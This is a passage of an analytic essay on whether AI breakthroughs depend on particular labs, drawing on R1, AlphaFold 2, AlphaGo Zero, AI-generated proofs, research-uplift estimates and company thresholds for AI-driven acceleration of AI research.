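OpenAI supplied that sign when it announced that RL on written reasoning worked, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ways to improve reasoning, each takes three months to try, and only one works. On average, it will need 5.5 tries, or 16.5 months. If a rival's announcement narrows the choice to two without describing the method, the average falls to 4.5 months.

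The lag also depends on the start date used. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, an early name for the work that led to o1. Measured from that report, the lag before R1 was fourteen months instead of four. The report was also a leak that showed competitors which research direction to pursue.

The ingredients of reasoning models were therefore widely available by early 2024, and several teams could combine them once they knew it would be worth the effort. Without o1, someone else would probably have built a reasoning model within a year or two. That is a guess, and the four-month lag adds little support for it.

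### Was DeepSeek's cheap model due anyway?

DeepSeek built R1 on an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3, and put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Many people took the low cost for a breakthrough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He compared it with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained nine to twelve months earlier.

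Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time V3 came out. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, which he put at another factor of two, so on trend it should have cost about eight times less. He said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 was exactly on trend, but if it cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper and so behind the trend. He thought R1 was even less interesting than V3 because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

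A reader on LessWrong objected that Amodei had passed over R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark considered "significantly more important than R1". The reader wondered whether the big laboratories already knew that a model could learn to reason without human examples. The answer would show whether this advance depended on DeepSeek, but outsiders can't check what the laboratories knew privately.

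Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay and not in reply to it, argues that American limits on chip sales may have pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. If so, laboratories with plenty of chips might have found the same savings later, or not at all.

Amodei had an interest in the outcome, as a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, but his arithmetic is reasonable. If DeepSeek's model was on the existing cost curve, somebody would likely have trained a model as good and as cheap at about that time, perhaps with other methods. But this doesn't show that costs would have kept falling without companies like DeepSeek, because their work is part of what produces the curve.

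### The lag of open models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide an ongoing measure of how fast followers catch up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would instead equal nearly seven months.

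Narrower tests also suggest a lag of more than four months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, since developers may train for public tests.

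Even a lag of eight to ten months is short, which counts against the idea that the leading companies hold secrets nobody else could find. But the lag only measures how soon others catch up with a leader, and they might have taken much longer without one to follow.

Followers can catch up more easily partly because they can train on the leader's output, as DistilBERT's developers did with BERT's. When DeepSeek's researchers trained a mid-sized model directly with RL, it scored 47 per cent on the mathematics competition. When they instead trained the same model on R1's answers, it scored 72.6 per cent.

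R1 may have benefited in this way too. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, which made o1 harder to copy.

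Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In June 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, so a later reasoning model from Meta would be weak evidence that the company could have developed one by itself. Even if Anthropic's speed-up since late 2025 repeats an earlier one at OpenAI, as has been suggested, that is also weak evidence of independent progress, because Anthropic's researchers could by then learn from OpenAI's example.

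### AlphaFold 2 before and after disclosure

Protein-structure prediction offers a rare chance to compare what rivals could do before and after they learned of an advance. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. They submit predictions before seeing anyone else's. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median accuracy of about 92 out of 100. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second, with a combined contest score less than half of AlphaFold 2's.

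DeepMind outlined its approach in a short talk at the conference in December 2020 but did not release the method. In June 2021 Baker's group posted a paper on RoseTTAFold, a system whose accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind published its full method and code a month later. The replication lag was six and a half months, counted from the contest results, which could suggest that the field was on the verge of the same advance.

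The contest entries suggest otherwise. Baker's group was among the best in the world and had worked on the problem for more than two decades, but it was still far behind DeepMind in the summer of 2020. The group's paper on RoseTTAFold lists ideas from DeepMind's talk that the group set out to explore, including replacing an older type of network with attention and training the whole system from sequence to structure at once. The group had to work out the details, and its design differed from DeepMind's, but it knew that the problem could be solved and roughly how to do it.

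Without AlphaFold 2, the same advance would probably have come years later. The other teams' 2020 entries don't fully show how the field would have done without DeepMind, because those teams had already learned from its first AlphaFold, which won the contest in 2018. But the entries are still much better evidence than the six and a half months RoseTTAFold took to follow AlphaFold 2, because the teams submitted them before anyone outside DeepMind knew what AlphaFold 2 could do.

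## How much of what an AI system achieves comes from knowledge people had already built up?

AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of its rivals in 2020, but it was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades. An advance can depend on one team even when most of the knowledge behind it came from other people. One way to measure how much a system relies on inherited knowledge is to remove some of it and see how much the system can still do. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the likely result years before anyone could run the experiment.

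### Is intelligence mostly social?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that also includes language, books, tools and other people. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language later. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and met few hard intellectual problems. Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole solves problems like building AI, and that no individual could. In his view, a superhuman AI would be one more contributor to that process, no more able than a person to design something smarter than itself.

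The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made a related case about human evolution in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers were as intelligent as the locals, but they didn't know how to find food there or make it safe to eat, and they couldn't work it out in time. Henrich argues that people copy one another so faithfully that small improvements accumulate over generations, until a community knows far more than any member could discover alone.

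Hanson expects a capable software system to need a great deal of content, such as facts, skills and specialised parts, that many companies build up over time. He thinks the overall design, which he calls architecture, matters less, so he doubted that a small team like Engelbart's could get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, and inferred that intelligence is always specialised. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is full of patterns, so a general learner can do well in it. His example is a coin with an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives:

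probability that the next flip is heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Suppose a program estimates a coin's chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads and two to the number of flips, then dividing the first total by the second. Before any flips, its estimate is 50 per cent. If 73 of the first 100 flips are heads, its estimate is 74/102, or 72.5 per cent. A program with the correct figure of 73 per cent built in does better at first, but its advantage has almost gone after 100 flips, and it would do badly with a coin that had a different chance of heads. Built-in knowledge reduces the amount of experience a learner needs, so its value depends on how much experience the learner can get.

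Yudkowsky accepts that children need human company but thinks this proves less than Chollet claims. Children have always grown up among people, so natural selection never favored a brain that could develop without them. The brain's visual areas also develop badly without light, and nobody concludes that the surroundings contain the ability to see.

Chollet also argued that if brains were the limiting factor, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power over the world. Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike for this comparison to be informative. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten working parts, and half the population had each part. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to favour the parts. Complex abilities are therefore common to nearly everyone, and we can learn little about what a different kind of mind could do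 by comparing Einstein with his neighbours. This is a good reply to Chollet's inference, but it doesn't establish how much a better mind would achieve with the same knowledge. The nearest real comparison is between people and chimpanzees.

### Did people outstrip chimpanzees through brains or culture?

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that humans are ahead of chimpanzees because of a better brain design. As Yudkowsky recalls in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Hanson replied that this lead looked like a one-time gain from allowing knowledge to accumulate through culture.

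The timing of human progress favours culture as the explanation. People with brains much like ours have existed for well over 100,000 years, but farming, writing and science all appeared in roughly the last 12,000. Better brains can't explain a change that came so long after them. On the other hand, chimpanzees raised in human homes pick up very little human culture. They may learn some signs and household habits, but never a full language.

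An experiment by Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) helps to reconcile these facts. They gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better on social tasks, such as copying a solution someone had shown them. At that age, the main human advantage seems to be learning from others. This fits Hanson's account, although the experiment can't show which other differences emerge as a child's brain matures.

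Yudkowsky points to the growth of our ancestors' brains over the past few million years. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution would have kept enlarging them only if the benefits of each increase outweighed the extra energy it required. He infers that the returns to a bigger brain were rising. But a bigger brain could have become more useful because there was more and more culture to learn, so this evidence fits both views.

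Dividing human achievement into a share from brains and a share from culture makes little sense, because a person without culture achieves little, and so does a chimpanzee surrounded by it. Ablation studies have the same problem when two components work only together. Removing either one eliminates the effect, so each seems to account for all of it.

Even if culture fully explains the large gain humans made, AI could bring another by passing on knowledge better. Hanson argues that people crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate culture, and that a new kind of mind can't cross it a second time. But human culture passes knowledge on slowly. Yudkowsky notes that every newborn has to start from scratch and that no brain can hold everything, whereas software can copy what it has learned. Evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would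 change Hanson's mind, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

### AlphaGo without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol began training by imitating expert players. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it learned.

A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through likely continuations, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first guess. The program plays against itself in this way, starting with random moves, and training then adjusts the network to reduce:

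loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the probability from the search and p is the probability from the network alone. The last term discourages extreme values of the parameters θ. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to the results of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses and goes further.

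After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that program 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, also beat AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program that used the new design but still learned from human games.

| Program | Human games | Hand-built features | Network and training design | Elo rating |
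|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | Old | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | New | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | New | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero had a better design than AlphaGo Lee, so its 100–0 win doesn't show that human knowledge of Go was harmful. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee while still using human games and features. AlphaGo Zero, which used neither, was a further 327 points stronger. That is less than a quarter of the total gain, and differences in training time may explain part of it. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, likewise credit the new algorithm with most of the improvement.

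Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours. This resembles the coin example, because human games gave the network a head start that millions of practice games made unnecessary.

AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on what people already knew about machine learning, although it did not use their knowledge of how to play Go well. Its designers also supplied the rules, a scoring method and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. Its search technique had been invented for computer Go, and its improved type of network, which added over 600 Elo points in a separate test, came from image recognition. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had already learned by playing themselves,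 but reached only a weak amateur level.

Yudkowsky considered the result evidence for his side of the debate. He wrote that centuries of accumulated Go knowledge were supposed to hold back rapid gains, but DeepMind had discarded all of it and its system played better. He also argued that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a fairly simple system and without any self-improving AI.

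Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool, like linear regression or a fast way to sort a list. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot for such tools. But he said most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected a system as broad as the world economy to need far more detail than a Go program. He accepted that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be evidence against his view.

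Language models have since provided evidence for both views. The same fairly simple design can write code, summarise legal documents and answer questions about chemistry, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Yet these models learn from accumulated content, in the form of trillions of words that people wrote. Go was unusually easy to learn without such content, because a program can play itself any number of times and the rules always determine who won. A model can't learn the history of France or the side effects of a drug by playing against itself.

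### Could a model rediscover relativity?

A language model needs human text to train on, but researchers can limit it to text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested this as a test in an interview on 17 February 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as proposing to train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count an AI that succeeded as artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with all the mental abilities that people have.

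Even in this test, the model could draw on much of Einstein's work. By 1911 he had published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and a prediction that gravity bends light. The people running the test would also know which problem to pose. If they asked the model to make gravity consistent with special relativity, it would not have to choose a promising question itself, much as OpenAI's announcement of o1 spared its rivals some of their search.

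The closest thing to such a model is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained only on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its training data was 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cut-off date comes from copyright law, because works from 1930 had just entered the public domain in the United States (Boing Boing, *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930*, 2026).

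Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* connects Talkie with Hassabis's question, but testing Talkie can't settle that question. General relativity was 15 years old by the model's cut-off, and newspapers and journals had covered it at length. A fair test would need a later discovery, such as nuclear fission in 1938, or a model with an earlier cut-off.

In other tests, Levine and colleagues measured the probabilities Talkie gave to the words in short descriptions of historical events from before and after 1930, to see how surprising the descriptions were to the model. They also tested it on programming in Python, a language that didn't exist until about 60 years after the model's cut-off, with a few example programs to learn from. In one task, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter and had to write the function that decodes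 it. The solution is to shift the letters back, which requires recognising the inverse operation but little knowledge of computers.

Leakage is a serious problem for tests of this kind. A library may record a 1960 reprint of a 1905 book under the original date, and the reprint may have a modern introduction or footnotes that mention later discoveries. One such page could give away an answer. Researchers may also introduce later knowledge after pretraining if they use a current model to write practice conversations or grade replies. The surprise measurements can help detect leakage, since a model that predicts the events of 1945 about as well as those of 1925 was probably trained on text about the later events.

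The shortage of old text is harder to overcome. By the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, 260 billion tokens are just enough for a model of Talkie's size. At roughly six operations per parameter for every token, training it took about 2 × 10²² operations, some 5,000 times fewer than MIT FutureTech's estimate for Claude Opus. There is even less text from before 1911. If a model like Talkie failed to discover relativity, it would most likely be because it was too weak to do advanced physics at all. A success would be much more informative, if the researchers could rule out leakage.

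### Questions without published answers

Researchers can test current models at full capability by withholding only the answer. In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent receives the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its work. The agent can use all published work, but it can't look up or remember the result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the first such tests with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that analyses tables can detect data unlike its training data. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional credit for experiments. They wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

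Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They rated originality somewhat higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with, but problems began when the agents tested them. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches on artificial data and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it started writing a paper arguing that no such approach could work, which the human author called "a huge leap".

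Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults the researchers later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new idea. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the money in just over two days and failed in much the same way, though it found realistic data to work with.

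The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators in advance, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

One explanation is that papers record what researchers found but rarely how they decided whether to keep working on an idea. Scientists learn how to decide this from colleagues and their own failures, so a model trained on published work may have learned the findings without much of the judgement. That would support Chollet and Henrich, who emphasise knowledge that a community has but no one member could work out alone. But there is little evidence for this explanation, and the collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or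 simply became stuck on their early conclusions.

The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Better models have come out since, and as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. In a newer benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write follow-ups to scientists' papers, and the same scientists judge them without being told which model wrote which. These agents inherit more existing knowledge than those in a shadow evaluation, because they start from a published result.

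*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), by contrast, has agents choose the question too. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave the five resulting papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. These scores suggest that the agents produced competent but incremental work, though AI reviewers are an imperfect measure of novelty.

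### Old ideas and new steps in the proofs of 2026

The AI proofs of 2026 give a very different impression of how far AI can go beyond existing knowledge. This may be partly because a computer can check every step of a proof, so deciding when the work is good enough takes less judgement.

Human knowledge can enter a proof through the model's training, through papers it reads or through a mathematician who guides it. In one case described by Gusev and Bernal Neira, no mathematician supplied ideas. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The hypothesis is that special points of a certain function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and, in August 2026, proved that over 66 per cent of the zeros lie on that line.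 The previous record, from 2020, was about 42 per cent. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Closely related human work already existed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce such breakdowns with rough forces. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, had extended their method to smooth forces for two related systems of equations and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its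 run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into its coding agent. Either way, the result looks like one that others would have reached without OpenAI, because another team was already close to it.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October seems to have departed further from existing work. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so a fast way to find them would also give fast ways to solve a vast class of problems for which none is known. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. She is a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, so she is well placed to recognise a new approach.

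Later the same month, OpenAI released a proof that the pure quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

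Moshkovitz was commenting on an idea in the Unique Games proof, while the committee was commenting on credit in the Yang–Mills proof, so their comments don't establish that the first was a breakthrough and the second derivative. How well a proof credits its sources doesn't show how original it is. But missing credit does make a result look more like a break with the past, especially to readers who don't know the earlier work.

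The Unique Games proof also owes its importance to earlier human work. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and other researchers spent two decades working out what would follow if it were true. The AI supplied the missing step, but without their work, the proof would have settled an obscure question.

Human breakthroughs depend on earlier work in the same way. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize Problem solved before 2026, using Ricci flow, a technique Richard Hamilton had introduced twenty years earlier. Perelman turned down the million-dollar prize, partly because he thought Hamilton deserved equal credit. Yet hardly anyone denies that the proof was a breakthrough, since Perelman found the ideas needed to overcome obstacles that had stopped Hamilton.

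Almost all breakthroughs in mathematics depend on earlier work, so that dependence doesn't rule one out. A better indication is how long capable people had the ingredients and failed to combine them. Experts had tried to resolve the Unique Games Conjecture for up to 24 years. For Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the related cases only weeks before. This measure isn't exact, since a crucial ingredient may itself be recent, but it separates the size of the new step from the amount of earlier work it builds on.

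It can be difficult to trace the earlier work behind an AI result. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, a computer can list every earlier theorem the proof uses. That list won't include a strategy taken from a paper whose theorems the proof never uses. A language model also keeps no reliable record of which texts an idea came from, so someone has to search the literature for precursors afterwards. An AI proof may look most original on the day of its release, before specialists have had time to recognise the earlier work it draws on.

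## When does faster progress count as recursive self-improvement?

When an AI finds a better way to train models, developers can use it to build a stronger AI, which may then find the next improvement sooner. A proof of a famous conjecture doesn't in itself make an AI better at finding the next proof. People disagree about how strong the feedback from one improvement to the next has to be before it counts as recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham report that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into its own development, while others reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. Anthropic uses the term strictly, for an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without people, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet".

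The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement would include using computers to design better computers, which engineers have done for decades, though few people would call it that. The strictest definition would exclude a feedback loop that still involves people, even if it is already powerful. Asking which of several claims the evidence supports is more useful than choosing between these definitions.

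### Five claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Researchers use AI to develop AI | Records of who or what did the work |
| AI speeds up the research | A comparison of similar work with and without AI |
| AI is the main cause of faster progress | A measured acceleration, and an estimate of progress without AI's help |
| The effect feeds back and grows | Several generations of models, each of which speeds up research more than the last |
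| Growth would sustain itself with compute held fixed | Estimates of how strongly each part of the loop responds to the others |

Good's 1965 argument depends on feedback, so faster progress counts as recursive self-improvement in his sense only if there is evidence for at least the fourth claim. Evidence for the weaker claims is much easier to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation in research does not demonstrate a sustained process, and that improving one component does not necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research.

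In February 2026, OpenAI described its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "instrumental in creating itself". A model cannot work on anything before it exists, so this must mean that early versions helped with later stages of development, such as finding bugs or checking test results. The phrase supports the claim that researchers use AI to develop AI. It also suggests that the work would have gone more slowly without the model, but not by how much. It is not evidence that AI was the main cause of OpenAI's progress, or that the model made the next one easier to improve.

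According to *The Recursive Loop*, a self-published account of the period, Anthropic's AI programming tool Claude Code was largely writing its own code by January 2026, and each bug fix made the next one faster. This feedback loop improves the tool, but better software around a model can save programmers a lot of time without making the model any more capable.

### How much faster do researchers work?

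The simplest way to estimate uplift is to ask the people who use AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. By November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting gains of about twelvefold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

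People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

Randomised trials would be the best evidence if researchers could still run them properly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks five times faster and the other half 1.2 times faster. If the developer withholds the first half, the trial will measure a speedup of only 1.2 times.

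The other problem was that many developers now run several AI agents at once. A developer who needs two hours for a task might set three agents to work on three tasks and finish all three in two hours. Each task still takes two hours, so a study that times tasks separately would find no gain. The trials had become unreliable partly because AI had become so useful, but METR concluded that newer models do speed developers up, probably by more than its raw data suggest.

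The amount of code merged can be measured without relying on anyone's impression. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

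Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what the eightfold increase might imply for research as a whole. He assumed that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and writing:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If AI multiplies code by M and leaves other work unchanged, output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, so β = 0.5 and an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

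The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for less of the other work. Kwa found that uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 if this substitution is easier or harder than the formula implies. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time on it as it gets faster to write. An eightfold rise in code would then require AI to have made coding about 23 times faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time on it, and a much smaller gain in speed would explain the same rise.

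The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2.1. People also write programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's example is a tool at METR that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. After allowing for such things, his central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

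Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including this one, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. It recommends using several together because each has different weaknesses.

### Who had the ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun?

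Even a large uplift could come from AI doing routine work faster while people supply the ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun provides a public record of both the routine work and the ideas. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, about 31-fold. With help from Claude Code, a researcher graded the depth of the idea behind each record and identified where it came from.

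| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | FlashAttention 3, a faster way to compute attention | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | Shortcut connections from an image-processing network | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | Muon, a new method for updating a model's parameters | 1.6× |

Measured in doublings, inventions supplied only about a seventh of the gain. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a 21-fold improvement, and deep ones multiplied that by about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. This is close to Hanson's picture of progress through many small contributions. But a speed-up in one contest can understate an idea's value. For example, developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted Muon.

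For four of the records, an AI agent shares credit with a person. None of the four ideas was deep, and all were imported or adapted. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

None of the four records set by AI agents relied on an invention, but this is only weak evidence that AI lacks original ideas. About a third of all records since January 2025 relied on inventions. If AI agents invented at the same rate, there would still be a 20 per cent chance that none of their four records relied on one, since (2/3)⁴ is about 0.2. METR also doesn't know how closely people directed the agents, how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed.

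In July 2026, METR tested agents on the contest, starting from record 78. It estimated from interviews that each further 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It found that people would start to achieve more than an agent for the same money at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR checked them again, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements before their progress slowed.

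In Anthropic's internal test, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview made code for training a small model run about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The different starting points probably explain much of the contrast, since dozens of people had already spent almost two years removing the easy inefficiencies from the NanoGPT code. AI companies' own training code is presumably closer to the NanoGPT code than to the code in Anthropic's test. However, METR tested agents working alone, and a researcher with an agent might do better than either would alone. Stronger models have also come out since.

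### The companies' thresholds

Uplift alone doesn't establish that AI is the main cause of faster progress, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Several companies plan stronger safeguards for when AI dramatically accelerates its own development, so they have defined what would count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether progress has doubled, with the automation of research or engineering plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

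*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes rules from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and proposes a common minimum. The table compares the second test with those rules and that minimum.

| Rule | Speed required | For how long | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2× | No fixed period | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant AI help |
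| OpenAI, April 2025 | 5× | Several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster | No fixed period | Historical rates |
| Proposed common minimum | 5× | At least three months | A fixed period, such as 2024 |

A company that progresses at twice the usual speed for a year gains the same lead as one that progresses at five times the usual speed for three months. The first makes 24 months of progress in 12 months and the second makes 15 months of progress in 3, so both end up 12 months ahead. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold rule because gaining the same lead in less time takes more advanced AI. Any company that accepts one of the existing rules should therefore accept theirs as a minimum.

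To apply it, they divide the gain in a company's ECI score between two of its leading models by the time between their releases:

rate = (new score − old score) ÷ years between releases

On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the rate was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast in the later period, well short of five times.

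This calculation doesn't test what caused the progress, so a company that bought enough chips could pass the threshold without any help from AI. Anterola and colleagues reply that very fast progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its origin. That is reasonable for a safety rule, but crossing the threshold still would not show that AI was improving itself. The measure is also retrospective, because researchers built Mythos Preview before they could use it in their work.

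### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

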